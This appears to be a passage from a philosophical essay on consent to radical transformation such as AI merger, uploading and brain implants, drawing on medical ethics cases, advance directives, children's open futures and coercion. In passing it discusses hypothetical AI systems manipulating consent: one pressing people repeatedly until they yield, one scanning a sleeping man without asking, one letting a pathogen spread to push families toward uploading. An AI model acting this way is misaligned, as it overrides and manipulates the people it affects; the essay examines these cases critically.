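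How much regret researchers find also depends on the question. In the 2022–2023 survey, 21.3% of sterilised women said they definitely or probably wanted a reversal, including 13.5% who said definitely. *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, an analysis of the same survey for 2015 to 2019, put regret at 10.2%. After adjusting for other factors, it found a statistically significant link to regret only for the woman's age at the time of the interview, with older women reporting less regret.

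Perhaps women stop minding that they were sterilized once they would be too old to have another baby anyway, or perhaps they make peace with what they can't change. Either way, anyone who judges a transformation by whether people approve of it afterwards has to say how long afterwards. A clinic could report less regret just by asking later. CREST avoided part of this problem by interviewing women repeatedly and reporting the chance of regret over the whole period.

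Some regret shows that the consent was poor. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of people who had gone through the official consent form still believed that the operation was reversible. In another, 28.6% of women who had had the operation said they had never discussed alternatives with their clinician. A five-year study described by the Guttmacher Institute found more regret among women whose relationships were full of conflict before the operation. A judge could have found these failures of information, and possibly of freedom, beforehand.

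Most of the women in CREST never expressed regret, and their approval is some evidence because so many others did express it. For the same reason, a merger clinic with a regret rate of 10% might deserve more trust than one with a rate of zero.

### When a device changes the person who decides

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into the brain through implanted electrodes, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Unlike sterilisation, it can change the mind that has to judge the treatment.

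*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old man whose stimulation for severe Parkinson's made him manic after three years. He behaved chaotically, believed he was a great man and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, he regained his insight and judgement, but his movement became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed, and they found no setting that avoided both problems.

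With the stimulation off, the patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind but a useless body. Turning it on would let him use his body again, but it would mean living in a psychiatric ward with permanent mania. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, because they considered him competent then. He chose to have it on and was legally committed to the ward, in line with his wishes.

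A test that requires approval both before and after a change would have kept one patient in bed for life. Brain stimulation let him leave his bed but made him manic, and he was then no longer competent to approve of anything. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, quotes the philosopher Walter Glannon's description of the paradox, in which the man's autonomous decision would make him lose the autonomy to decide later whether to go on. Another philosopher, Felicitas Kraemer, suggested that he may have felt more like himself with the stimulation on. Richter objects that this is speculation, since nobody has the patient's own account.

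In another case, the patient's approval is suspect. A woman received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The stimulation didn't help the disorder but made her noticeably happier, and she asked her doctors to continue. The case appears in a review of 100 publications on removing such devices by Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*. Her happiness may be a good reason to keep the device, since plenty of people take a medicine for one thing and value it for another. But Tessa's procedure would produce the same happiness, and a judge couldn't tell the two cases apart from the woman's request alone. The judge could learn more by having the device switched off for a few weeks and then asking her again.

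Asking a patient with the device on and again with it off doesn't solve the problem if the two answers conflict. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* (Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu, 2015) discusses patients whose illness has become part of who they are and what they seem to want. Stimulation might give such a patient a desire to eat, or more control over the compulsion not to. If she then chose to continue, the device might have produced that preference, but if she refused with the device off, the anorexia might have produced the refusal. Neither setting is therefore a neutral one in which to decide.

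Maslen and colleagues think much depends on how the device works. A patient who already believes she ought to eat, and gains the control to do it, is better able to act on her own judgement. But if a patient who values being thin suddenly craves food, her new desire conflicts with her judgement. Owen could likewise ask whether merger will help him do what he already thinks worth doing, or give him new wants and leave him to find reasons for them.

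Medical ethics offers little guidance on which choice a doctor should follow when a patient chooses differently on and off deep brain stimulation, according to *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*. Such conflicts may be uncommon. The paper cites a small body of research on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose behaviour changed after treatment but whose basic values mostly seem to have stayed the same. This is only modest comfort for Owen, because merger is supposed to change people much more deeply.

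### People who had to give up an implant

Reversing a change can also do harm. Rita Leggett, who had severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that predicted her seizures. The Star-Telegram reports that for two years she could drive and see people, and she felt more capable of making good decisions. She came to feel that she and the device had become one, but NeuroVista, the company behind the trial, then went bankrupt.

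Leggett and her husband looked into a second mortgage to keep the implant. She eventually agreed to its removal, and described switching it off as the start of a period of mourning. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which draws on interviews over six years with one participant in this trial, reports lasting trauma after the removal and the loss of abilities the device had given her.

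She had joined the trial to get some control over her seizures, and she got it. A sceptic could say that she loved the device because it had changed her, but her approval rested largely on a purpose she had before the change. This helps somewhat with the problem of later approval, because a judge can ask whether the transformed person's reasons would have made sense to the earlier one or appeared only with the change.

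Some ethicists quoted by Vooijs and colleagues conclude from this case that doctors should get consent twice, once before implantation, from the patient, and again before any removal, from the person she has since become. On this view, Leggett's consent to the implant did not cover its removal. But her second consent was hardly free, because her only alternative was to keep a device that nobody would maintain.

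Leggett's transformation could be reversed, but somebody else decided when. An upload would be in a similar position if a company owned the computers it ran on. So when a clinic describes a transformation as reversible, a judge should ask who can reverse it. If the clinic's creditors can, reversibility reduces the patient's self-direction instead of protecting it.

Hers is a single case, and Vooijs and colleagues found that papers on removal rarely report what users think. In 83% of the publications, medical complications such as infection led to removal. For some patients with Parkinson's, removal itself caused severe withdrawal, with failing control of heart rate and blood pressure, and some nearly died.

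### Whether people may sign away their freedom

The man with Parkinson's gave up his capacity to decide, and his doctors let him. John Stuart Mill might have hesitated to allow it. *On Liberty* argues that an adult should not be free to sell himself as a slave. Mill's reason, which applies to more than slavery, is that the man would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it.

Mill wrote that the principle of freedom can't require that a man be "free not to be free" by selling himself into slavery. He thought others should let a man run his own life because his choices show what he finds desirable, or at least bearable. Staying in an arrangement is evidence that it suits him only if he could leave, and a slave can't. By selling himself, he gives up every later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

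A rule against every permanent loss of freedom would forbid too much. A patient who refuses a ventilator gives up all her later choices, and most people think she should be allowed to. A woman who has her tubes tied gives up one option for good, but she keeps the ability to weigh up her life, change her mind about it and act on the change in other ways, for instance by adopting. Tessa may have actually lost that ability, which the slave loses in law.

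Mill's remedy, making the contract void, also works better for slavery than for merger. If the law won't enforce the contract, the man who sold himself can walk away, and nobody has to stop him from signing. A permanent merger needs no court to enforce it. The only way to protect Owen's later freedom is to stop him beforehand, so a defender of self-direction has to either restrict his freedom now or risk the loss of all his later choices.

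People sometimes bind themselves for good reasons. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged them to let him go. Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar agreement while they are well, telling their doctors to treat them during the next episode even if they refuse. These agreements are called Ulysses contracts.

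Instructions to refuse one's own later requests quickly become difficult to apply, as an everyday case from Carroll and colleagues shows. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. She is of sound mind, and may just be hungry or may have reconsidered how she wants to live.

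Ulysses' order was easy to defend because the song impaired his judgment only while it lasted. Afterwards he would be himself again and could thank or blame his crew for obeying. Most of this isn't true of Alice at dinner time, and perhaps none of it is true of merged Owen. He won't return to his earlier state, and he may reason better than the man who bound him.

Suppose that before the merger, Owen signs an order requiring the clinic to disconnect him if he ever stops visiting his father. Five years later he has stopped, but he is calm and lucid and doesn't want to be disconnected. Richter discusses a similar instruction for brain implants and thinks it could help if the patient has lost the ability to decide, as in untreatable mania. But if only the patient's personality has changed, he thinks removing the device against their will would go too far, even if they asked for it in advance.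 That seems right for most changes, though it leaves the earlier Owen unprotected against becoming a lucid person he would have dreaded.

A Ulysses contract could also commit Owen to continuing. He might tell the clinic to carry on if he panics halfway, because everyone does. This is easier to accept if the panic is brief and he can still leave once it passes. If he can't leave, the clinic is asking him to waive his last chance to refuse, and a judge should be suspicious of the clause however clearly Owen wrote it.

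So self-direction is compatible with giving up options, or even handing over control for a while, but it counts heavily against permanently losing the ability to choose. In the Parkinson's case, though, every life available to the patient was terrible, and he had to give up either his judgement or nearly everything he could do with it. His consent was valid but his self-direction ended, so he would fail a process test that requires both. Yet it is hard to see what his doctors should have done instead.

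### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to divide the change into small steps and to put the permanent ones last. Owen could link to the AI for an hour, then a weekend, then a month. Suppose the early stages would reveal three quarters of bad mergers while he could still withdraw for a total loss of 2. The rest would still cost him 12. His expected gain would be

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12) = 4.2

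compared with 1.2 for merging all at once. The price is time, repeated procedures and perhaps some miserable intermediate stages, since half a merger might be worse than either none or a whole one. Small steps also make slow drift harder to notice, so the clinic should compare Owen at each stage with the man who first walked in.

Waiting periods give people time to think. In 1976, after revelations that women had been sterilised involuntarily, the United States government introduced a consent form that patients with public insurance must sign at least 30 days before sterilisation. Critics cited by Chiang and colleagues say the rule leaves poorer women less free to choose when to have the operation. For some of them, this protection against coercion has become an obstacle that women with private insurance don't face.

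Thirty days may also be the wrong length. In the persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect had faded after five to ten months, but nobody knows how much would have faded after one. Waiting a month also does little to help someone who has misunderstood the form. A merger clinic would do better to tie the wait to something Owen could learn in that time, such as the next results from earlier customers, and to shorten the wait for people like Ruth, who may not live to see those results.

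Repeated consent means asking again at each stage. Doctors who use brain stimulation already have to do something like this, because treatment continues for years and they can change the settings. Each question takes little effort, but people who face a hundred consent screens stop reading them. Repeated consent also means less as the change goes deeper. Carroll and colleagues note that updating an AI on a person's latest preferences may not free her from a state she has become locked into, because she may say that she wants to stay in it.

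The merger should therefore go further only if Owen says yes again, and a single no should stop it. The clinic must not keep asking until he gives in, as Celest-A.I. did with its players. If he says no, he must stay at the present stage, at least until doctors know that going back is safe. If the clinic disconnected him because of a forgotten form, he could go into withdrawal, as the patients with Parkinson's did.

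It would also help if Owen wrote down at the start what he wants from merger and what would make him stop. Someone could read it back to him at later stages. If he has changed his mind about all of it, he should be able to explain why in terms his father could follow, though the change alone doesn't prove anything has gone wrong.

Being able to reverse a transformation is the most valuable safeguard and the most expensive. Vooijs and colleagues cite an average cost of $12,729 for removing one deep brain stimulation system, which involves taking out only some wires and a battery. To make it possible to separate Owen from an AI after ten years, someone would have to maintain the equipment, keep Owen's brain able to work alone, and set money aside in case the company failed. Keeping his brain in practice might require regular time disconnected, which would defeat much of the purpose of merging.

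Doctors may also be reluctant to reverse a transformation. *The ethics of explantation* discusses patients who demand the removal of an implant although it will harm them. Patients may stop a treatment, but stopping this one requires harmful surgery, which doctors should not perform. If merged Owen wanted to separate, and separation would destroy half of his memories, his surgeon would face the same conflict.

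The option to reverse a change helps only someone who wants to use it. Even if Tessa had a switch by her bed that undid everything, she would never touch it. For a change like hers, the clinic could make the effect wear off after a month. She would then be anxious again, but she would have her earlier mind when she decided whether to renew it.

None of this works for Ruth if the scan destroys her brain. The clinic can put everything reversible first, and she can talk to earlier uploads, but she still can't undo the scan. A future clinic might offer to preserve her brain when she dies and scan it years later, once the results from other patients are known. If preservation worked, she would get the benefit of waiting even though her heart would not have lasted that long. But she couldn't learn the results herself, so somebody else would have to decide whether to wake her.

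## People who cannot consent

Once Ruth's brain is in storage, she can't answer questions, but she may have left instructions. Maya, who is six, can't leave such instructions because she doesn't understand what a lifetime as a program would mean. Nobody can ask a child who hasn't been conceived whether she wants to be posthuman. A test that accepted only the changes people chose for themselves would rule out every change to people like these, including some that would save their lives. The alternative is a proxy decision, in which someone else chooses for a person who can't consent.

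How much a proxy can learn about the person's own wishes varies a great deal:

| Person | What a proxy can learn about her wishes | Usual substitute for consent |
|---|---|---|
| Young child | What she likes now, but not what she will value as an adult | Best interests, often with a duty to keep her options open |
| Adult who never had capacity | What she enjoys and cares about | Best interests |
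| Adult who has lost capacity | Her earlier decisions and values, and present wishes that may conflict with them | Advance directive, then substituted judgement, then best interests |
| Unconscious person, or one preserved after death | Her earlier decisions and values | The same, as far as they apply |
| Person not yet conceived | Nothing | None that people agree on |

### Three substitutes for consent

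The order in the third row comes from law and medical ethics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Doctors first look for an advance directive, an instruction the patient left while she still had capacity. If there isn't one, a proxy uses substituted judgement, which means trying to work out what she would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about her values, or she never had capacity, the proxy asks what would be best for her. The first two methods are meant to respect her autonomy, and the third is meant to promote her welfare.

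A proxy should decide only for someone who can't be asked in time. The scan of Ruth's neighbour in his sleep was therefore not a case for substituted judgement, even though the AI predicted that he would approve. He was going to wake up at seven, and the AI could have asked him then.

Suppose instead that a fall has left the neighbour in a permanent coma. His family could reasonably ask what he would have wanted. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that the right to autonomy covers only an actual past decision, made with circumstances like the present ones in mind. On this view, the family's guess about what would suit the neighbour's character may help show what is good for him, but it doesn't make the decision his. If Dworkin is right, even an accurate guess would leave a gap in the chain of choices from the neighbour to his upload.

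The family then has to rely on his best interests, which are unusually hard to judge because the family must decide whether the uploaded program would be him. A decision about a ventilator doesn't raise this question, since everyone agrees that the patient kept on it is the same person. Ruth could leave the question open and take the risk for herself. People need a better reason to take that risk with somebody else's life, though a permanent coma may be one, because he has so little left to lose.

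A directive works best for unconscious patients like him because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they have no present interests that could conflict with their earlier ones. If the upload succeeds, he will also be able to say what he thinks of it, which a patient can't do after his family switches off the ventilator. He might be furious, so the clinic should agree to stop the program if he asks for that with a clear head and after some time to think.

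Ruth's brain is in storage, so her directive may be very old when someone reads it. Suppose she told the clinic to wake her once nine in ten uploads were content. In 2090, nine in ten are, but one company owns all of them and decides when they run. She didn't foresee this, so it isn't clear that her instruction applies. She would have done better to say what she was afraid of, name someone to interpret her wishes, and include a way to replace that person.

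Whoever decides for the person can usually wait, as long as the stored brain does not deteriorate. Waiting becomes dangerous if the company storing it is about to go bankrupt, as the maker of Rita Leggett's implant did.

Dworkin's later work offers an answer to people who would say that Ruth is dead and no longer has any interests to protect. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests in having what one cares about come true. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead. Ruth's wish about when to wake could matter in the same way.

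### A contented patient and her earlier wishes

Dworkin's best-known example is Margo, a real woman with advanced dementia. The medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia (Bae 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, ask what her doctors should do if she then caught an easily treatable pneumonia.

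Dworkin would follow the directive. His 1986 paper considers two reasons for respecting people's choices. One is that people usually know best what is good for them. This reason gives little support to a directive, because its author is predicting how she will feel in a condition she has never been in. The other is that autonomy lets people shape a whole life according to their own values. Someone who cares about the shape of her life may care very much about how it ends, so Dworkin thinks her directive deserves respect even if she no longer understands it.

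Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. After an accident, the man is about to die and begs for blood. If he is of sound mind, he has changed his decision, and the doctors should give him the blood. But if the accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered, Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy, because he wasn't in a condition to change his mind.

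Dworkin admits that this argument has "austere consequences". It implies that a patient with dementia who pleads for life-saving treatment has a right, based on his own autonomy, to be refused it. Others may have good reasons to treat him anyway, such as ordinary humanity, but Dworkin insists that they would be acting against the patient's autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects this. She argued in 1986 that a decision made today can affect only a patient's present and future, so it should serve the patient who is there now. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that healthy people tend to underrate life with an illness and that their directives can reflect this, since patients with dementia often adapt to lives they would once have dreaded. Many also forget the values behind their directives. She wants families and doctors to reject options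 that would distress the patient, and the law to limit what a directive can require.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between these two. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's may be too confused to run her own life but still believe her family matters. Jaworska thinks the woman's capacity to value things is enough to give her present interests authority, and that a proxy should help her act on them. This view protects fewer patients than Dresser's, because some people with severe dementia may no longer value anything in that sense.

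Suppose Walter, a retired chess teacher, wrote this directive while he was well: "If I get dementia, upload me and repair my memory, whatever I say at the time." He is now 79 and has dementia. He spends his days happily feeding pigeons, but he cries whenever a nurse takes him near the scanner.

Dworkin's argument supports the scan, and in one respect it is stronger here than in Margo's case, because the repaired Walter might be able to say whether the clinic had done right, like the Witness who regains his senses, while Margo would never recover to judge her doctors. Dresser's argument supports leaving him with the pigeons, since the scan would frighten him and end a life he enjoys. If the repaired Walter thanked the clinic, that would show he had his old values back, but not that the clinic had treated the frightened man well.

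The directive also has force only if Walter remains the same person through both the dementia and the upload. Dworkin says he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if personal identity did not survive dementia. If it does not, the person who signed the directive was someone other than the current patient. And if identity does not survive the upload, the clinic will kill the patient and create a different person.

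Dworkin's theory does help protect people from losing the right to make a decision because others think it is too complicated for them, a danger that enhancement would make worse. Doctors usually judge capacity in relation to a particular decision, so a person may be able to choose a care home but not manage a complicated investment. An AI or a posthuman might argue that uploading is too complicated for any ordinary adult, and start deciding for everyone. Dworkin bases the right to autonomy on a more general capacity to direct one's life by one's own values. Owen has that capacity, even if he can't follow the engineering. The clinic still has to explain the risks to him, but being cleverer than he is doesn't give anyone the right to choose for him.

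### Adults who never had capacity

Iris is thirty and has had a severe learning disability since birth. Nobody can reconstruct what she would have decided about an operation, because she has never been able to make that kind of decision. Her proxy therefore has to consider her best interests.

This can mean more than general goods such as comfort and a long life. Iris loves swimming and her sister, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a proxy should take such attachments seriously. They don't settle everything, since she may want something that she can't see would ruin what she cares about more. But a proxy who knew her would hesitate to approve an upload that left her unable to swim or to recognise her sister.

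The harder offer is an implant that would give Iris ordinary intelligence. Afterwards she could consent to things for herself, and she could also regret the operation. She might lose interest in the pool and find her sister dull. Her proxy cannot appeal to any choice Iris has made, and so must either accept the implant on the view that a life with more understanding is better, or decline it on the view that her present life is good enough to be worth protecting from so large a change.

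A smaller, reversible change could give Iris some part in the decision. If an implant let her understand a simple question about whether to go further, her proxy could ask her, though the implant might influence her answer.

### Children and options that close

Maya will probably be able to decide for herself in ten or twelve years, so the obvious course is to wait. In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known argument for waiting. He thought that some rights belong to adults because exercising them takes an adult's judgement, but that other people can violate them while the person is still a child. A two-month-old baby can't walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to do so. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", and together they make up the child's right to an open future.

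Either choice would close off options for Maya. She couldn't get her body back after uploading, which seems to weigh strongly against it, but an upload might live for centuries and do things that no biological person could. This leaves open the question of how many options a child has a right to.

In *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, Millum distinguishes three readings of this right. On a strong reading, adults must protect every option the grown child might permissibly choose. On a moderate reading, they must leave her a reasonable range, and on a weak one they only have to let her develop the capacity to choose. Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading, which Millum finds implausible. The moderate reading is more sensible, but we can't tell from Feinberg's argument which options belong in a reasonable range.

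Millum also doubts that a person's future autonomy can oblige anyone to do anything now. Suppose Amitabh refused to lend his pen yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but says yes today. His friend may take the pen, because respecting his autonomy means respecting what he decides now. A child who isn't yet autonomous has made no decision of that kind. In *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that justified claims about an open future rest on the child's interests or on other rights. If so, a judge who asks about Maya's open future is asking what would be good for her.

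Waiting until a deaf child can consent to a cochlear implant can remove the choice that waiting was meant to protect. The implant bypasses damaged cells in the ear and sends sound signals to the hearing nerve. A child who was born deaf learns to use one far better if surgeons implant it early. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Rehabilitation Outcomes Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation*, report that the brain's hearing system adapts best during roughly the first three and a half years of life, and that its capacity to adapt has fallen greatly by age seven. The current consensus for children with severe to profound deafness in both ears is to implant before 12 months.

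Parents who wait until their daughter is sixteen can ask for her consent, but the implant will be much less useful to her by then. If they go ahead when she is ten months old, she gets the full benefit but has no say in the decision.

Many Deaf people object to cochlear implants for children because they belong to a community with its own language and culture, and they see implants as an attempt to remove Deaf identity by treating it as a defect. Bradfield (2021), in *Hearing Parents' Voices*, replies that a child with an implant can learn both sign language and speech, and can still join the Deaf community as an adult. He concludes that implants generally improve children's lives and widen their options. But he doesn't think the state should force them on families who refuse, because an implant needs years of committed care to work and compulsion could damage the relationship between parent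 and child.

Suppose a brain link to an AI also worked fully only if surgeons put it in before the age of three. Parents couldn't avoid the decision by postponing it. They would have less information than the parents of a deaf baby do today, because cochlear implants have a record of several decades and give children a sense that most people have. The link might also shape the values the child later used to judge it. A woman linked since infancy might be delighted with the link, but she would never have had any other mind to compare hers with.

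### Leaving people as they are

An appealing response to these difficulties is to leave anyone who can't consent unchanged by default. People know what an ordinary human life is like, and a child who stays biological can usually change later, while one who uploads may never be able to go back. This default also removes an AI's reason to seek out people who can't say no.

International guidance on brain technology takes a similar position on healthy children. In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which covers devices that interact with the nervous system. It isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* explains. It allows states to permit children's use of neurotechnology for medical purposes and for other well-justified purposes in the child's best interests, such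 as helping pupils with learning difficulties. Under the Recommendation, healthy children with full cognitive function should not receive neurotechnology merely to improve their performance.

The Recommendation also upholds children's right to express their views on matters that affect them, and says states should help them make free and informed decisions. It rules out open or hidden coercion, particularly of children, older people, and people with disabilities or mental health conditions. The summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions gives no procedure for deciding for an adult who lacks capacity, so it would give Iris's proxy little help beyond a warning against coercion.

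Under these rules, a clinic shouldn't upload Maya while she is healthy. If she had a fatal disease and one good year left, a clinic would call the upload a treatment, but it is a treatment only if she survives the upload.

As a rough calculation, let p be the chance that an upload would really be Maya and would have 140 good years. If a healthy Maya can expect 70 good years, uploading gives her more only if p × 140 > 70, or p is above one half. If her illness leaves her one year, p only has to be just over 0.7%. A cautious default that protects a healthy Maya could therefore deprive a dying Maya of nearly all the good years she might have had.

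The calculation changes again if an upload could go terribly wrong. Let r be the chance of 140 years of misery, each as bad as a good year is good. Uploading is then better for the dying Maya only if

(p − r) × 140 > 1

and if the two chances are equal, she should have her year. No medical trial can measure p completely either, because it depends partly on whether a program can be the same person as a child. If the disease spares her brain, her parents could let her have the year first and decide about the scan at the end of it. They would then lose little by trying it, but they would still have to worry about r.

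Unmodified life could also become dangerous for everyone. If an engineered fungus spread through the air and killed most children before they were ten, leaving a baby unchanged would no longer be cautious. A proxy should look for the smallest change that would make her safe, perhaps an altered gene in her lungs, before considering anything that rebuilds her mind. If her parents refused even that small change, a court might overrule them, as courts have done when Jehovah's Witness parents refused life-saving transfusions for their children.

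A judge would want to know where the fungus came from. If an AI let it spread so that families would choose uploading, their consent was manufactured, like that of the people who left Celest-A.I.'s emptying cities. But the babies would still need protection, so learning that the process was corrupt wouldn't settle what their parents should do next.

### Designing people who do not exist yet

Owen has merged with his AI and now wants a daughter whose genes will make her well suited to merger. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to designing children in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He thought such a daughter might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, because her father had written part of it for his own purposes. If Owen had only pressed her to learn the piano, she could have argued with him and later quit, but she can't give up the genes he chose. Habermas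 also worried about equality between generations, since she could never design Owen as he designed her. He accepted genetic treatment for severe disease, because a doctor can safely assume that anyone would agree to avoid such a disease.

One reply is that nobody consents to an unmodified nature either. A shy woman didn't choose to be shy, and she can't contest her genes any more than Owen's daughter can. Habermas answers by distinguishing chance from another person's will, since nobody gave the shy woman her genes to make her live in a particular way.

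That difference becomes smaller once parents can choose. If Owen could easily prevent his daughter from inheriting a crippling anxiety and does nothing, her anxiety is partly his decision. Still, he hasn't designed her for a purpose of his own. Habermas's objection seems strongest against traits that serve the parent's plans, such as a built-in wish to merge, and weakest against health or a good memory, which a child could use in almost any life. Opponents of genetic engineering often appeal to the child's right to an open future, but how such changes might threaten that right is much disputed, according to *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future*.

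The daughter may not be able to say that Owen made her worse off, because if he had chosen a different embryo, someone else would have been born. In a passage quoted in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Feinberg says that in such cases parents wrong a child if they bring her into the world without certain very minimal conditions of wellbeing. A contented posthuman would easily meet that standard.

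Suppose that many parents make choices like Owen's, and in each generation a fifth of the remaining unmodified families have children so different that they can't interbreed with ordinary humans. If all families are the same size and nobody reverses the change, about 11% of people will be unmodified after ten generations, and about one in 70,000 after fifty. *Homo sapiens* may eventually disappear through the free choices of individual families. Unlike a generation that agrees to have no more children, these parents never decide to end the species.

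It is hard even to describe this as a loss under a process test, because nobody forced the parents and the children had no earlier selves to be wronged. Under the Metaculus rule, humanity's survival would depend on whether the children grew in artificial wombs, which seems a strange criterion. Discussions of future people often assume that humanity will survive. Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, openly begins from the unproved assumption that there will be human beings in five hundred years.

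### Whether enhancement could make extinction a duty

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) asks whether people might even be obliged to bring this about. He starts from the principle of procreative beneficence, Julian Savulescu's view that parents who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda extends the principle to the whole species, so that humanity should direct enhancement towards creating posthumans if they would have much better lives than humans.

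A strictly impartial utilitarian, who cares about total wellbeing and not about who enjoys it, might go further. If each posthuman had twice the wellbeing of a human, replacing humans could greatly increase the total over a long future. On this view, humans would then have a duty to go extinct, as a kind of collective self-sacrifice.

Rueda rejects that conclusion for three reasons. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably have to live side by side, with a risk of new hierarchies or violence. The generations in between would bear the burdens of the project for a benefit that might never arrive, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end it before it was finished. Nobody knows what posthumans would value. They might not want the lives that humans had planned for them, and might even decide to replace themselves with something even better.

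These are good reasons against a deliberate programme to replace humanity, but they are weaker against a slow change that nobody plans. Rueda acknowledges that even moderate enhancements, which parents choose for their immediate benefits, might together produce a new species in the very long run, and he does not resolve the problem.

A duty to have the best child would also threaten the freedom that a process test relies on. In Oxford University Press's *Playing to lose*, the philosopher Susan Levin argues that transhumanists hold two incompatible views. They tell critics who mention eugenics that parents will decide for themselves, but when they defend enhancement, they treat refusing to enhance a child as a mistake or a wrong. Savulescu and his co-author Guy Kahane reply that this duty is moral and that the law shouldn't enforce it. Levin thinks their utilitarian reasoning makes this distinction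 hard to maintain. Even without a law, parents who keep hearing that they are harming their child may not feel free to refuse enhancement.

### What the process test has to borrow

A process test is still useful when someone else decides. A judge can ask whether Iris's proxy would profit from the operation, whether Maya's parents had honest advice, and whether anybody listened to Maya. The judge can apply the checks for manufactured consent to the parents, since an AI can influence them even if it can't influence a baby. She can also insist on reversible steps wherever possible.

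But even a good procedure needs a standard for its decisions, and in these cases that standard depends increasingly on judgments about the result. If Ruth left a clear directive, a judge still has to decide whether it fits the new circumstances and whether the upload would be Ruth. For Walter, the judge also has to decide how much his present happiness counts. For Iris and Maya, the decision depends almost entirely on which lives are good and which options are worth keeping. For people not yet conceived, the judge can examine only the parents' choices, and the parents' right to make those choices must have limits that don't come from consent.

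Suppose a couple take honest advice, think for years, and then freely choose to design a son who will be perfectly happy to clean a company's servers for the rest of his life. He will never complain. Anyone who thinks the parents did something terrible has to object to the kind of person they made, rather than to how they decided.

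## Judging a whole population

Being allowed to stop matters a great deal to most people, but it makes no difference to the couple's son, because he will never want to do anything but clean servers. Consent to transformation counts for little if the person couldn't have refused and still had a decent life. In a whole population, how much a person gives up by refusing depends on how many others have already consented.

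### Threats, offers and a worsening background

Imagine that Owen hasn't merged and doesn't want to. His government might threaten to take his house unless he merges. A clinic might offer him a year's salary to do it. Or he might receive no threat or offer, but over ten years merged people take most of the jobs in his trade, his bank stops serving customers who can't connect to it directly, and young doctors stop learning to treat unmerged brains.

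The government is threatening Owen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of the account in Nozick's 1969 article, which philosophers still start from. In this version, one person coerces another if he aims to stop her doing something, credibly tells her that he will make her worse off if she does it, and she holds back partly for that reason. If Owen merges to save his house, the government's threat meets all these conditions, but his bank may meet none of them, since it may not care whether he merges.

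The clinic could word its offer like a threat: "If you don't merge, you won't get the money." To tell an offer from a threat, a judge needs a baseline to compare with the result of refusing. Refusing the clinic leaves Owen no worse off than before, because he never had the year's salary, but he would be worse off if refusing meant losing the house he already owns.

The baseline is harder to choose when someone's ordinary situation is already unjust. In Nozick's example, an owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick used whichever baseline the slave would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

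Owen could face the same ambiguity. If no firm in his trade still hires unmerged people, an employer who says "merge and I'll take you on" improves his prospects. By that standard, the worse life gets for people who refuse, the more generous clinics and employers look. A judge who wants to avoid this result has to decide what people who refuse are owed.

The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be, often because her rights would be violated, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he allowed for several baselines for judging whether she would be worse off, and which one to use depends on what is at issue.

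Another philosopher, David Zimmerman, imagined a destitute person on an island and an employer who offers her work for a pittance. Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive if the employer is stopping her from leaving, say by preventing anyone from building boats, but if he merely found her there, he may be exploiting her without coercing her. A company that lobbied to close the last schools for unmerged children, and then sold merger to their parents, would resemble the employer who stops the boats from being built, while a company that arrived after the schools had closed for lack of pupils would not.

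Kiener reports in *Coercion* that almost all theorists think only people or groups, not circumstances, can coerce. Ruth's case suggests why. Her failing heart leaves her no good alternative to uploading, but nobody would say her heart coerced her.

That seems to imply that Owen's consent is sound too if he gives in to circumstances that nobody designed. But Ruth's heart would have failed in any society, whereas Owen's old life disappeared because other people merged. A judge deciding whether the spread of merger was acceptable can't count his surrender in its favour, because then any change that went far enough could be justified by the consent it produced.

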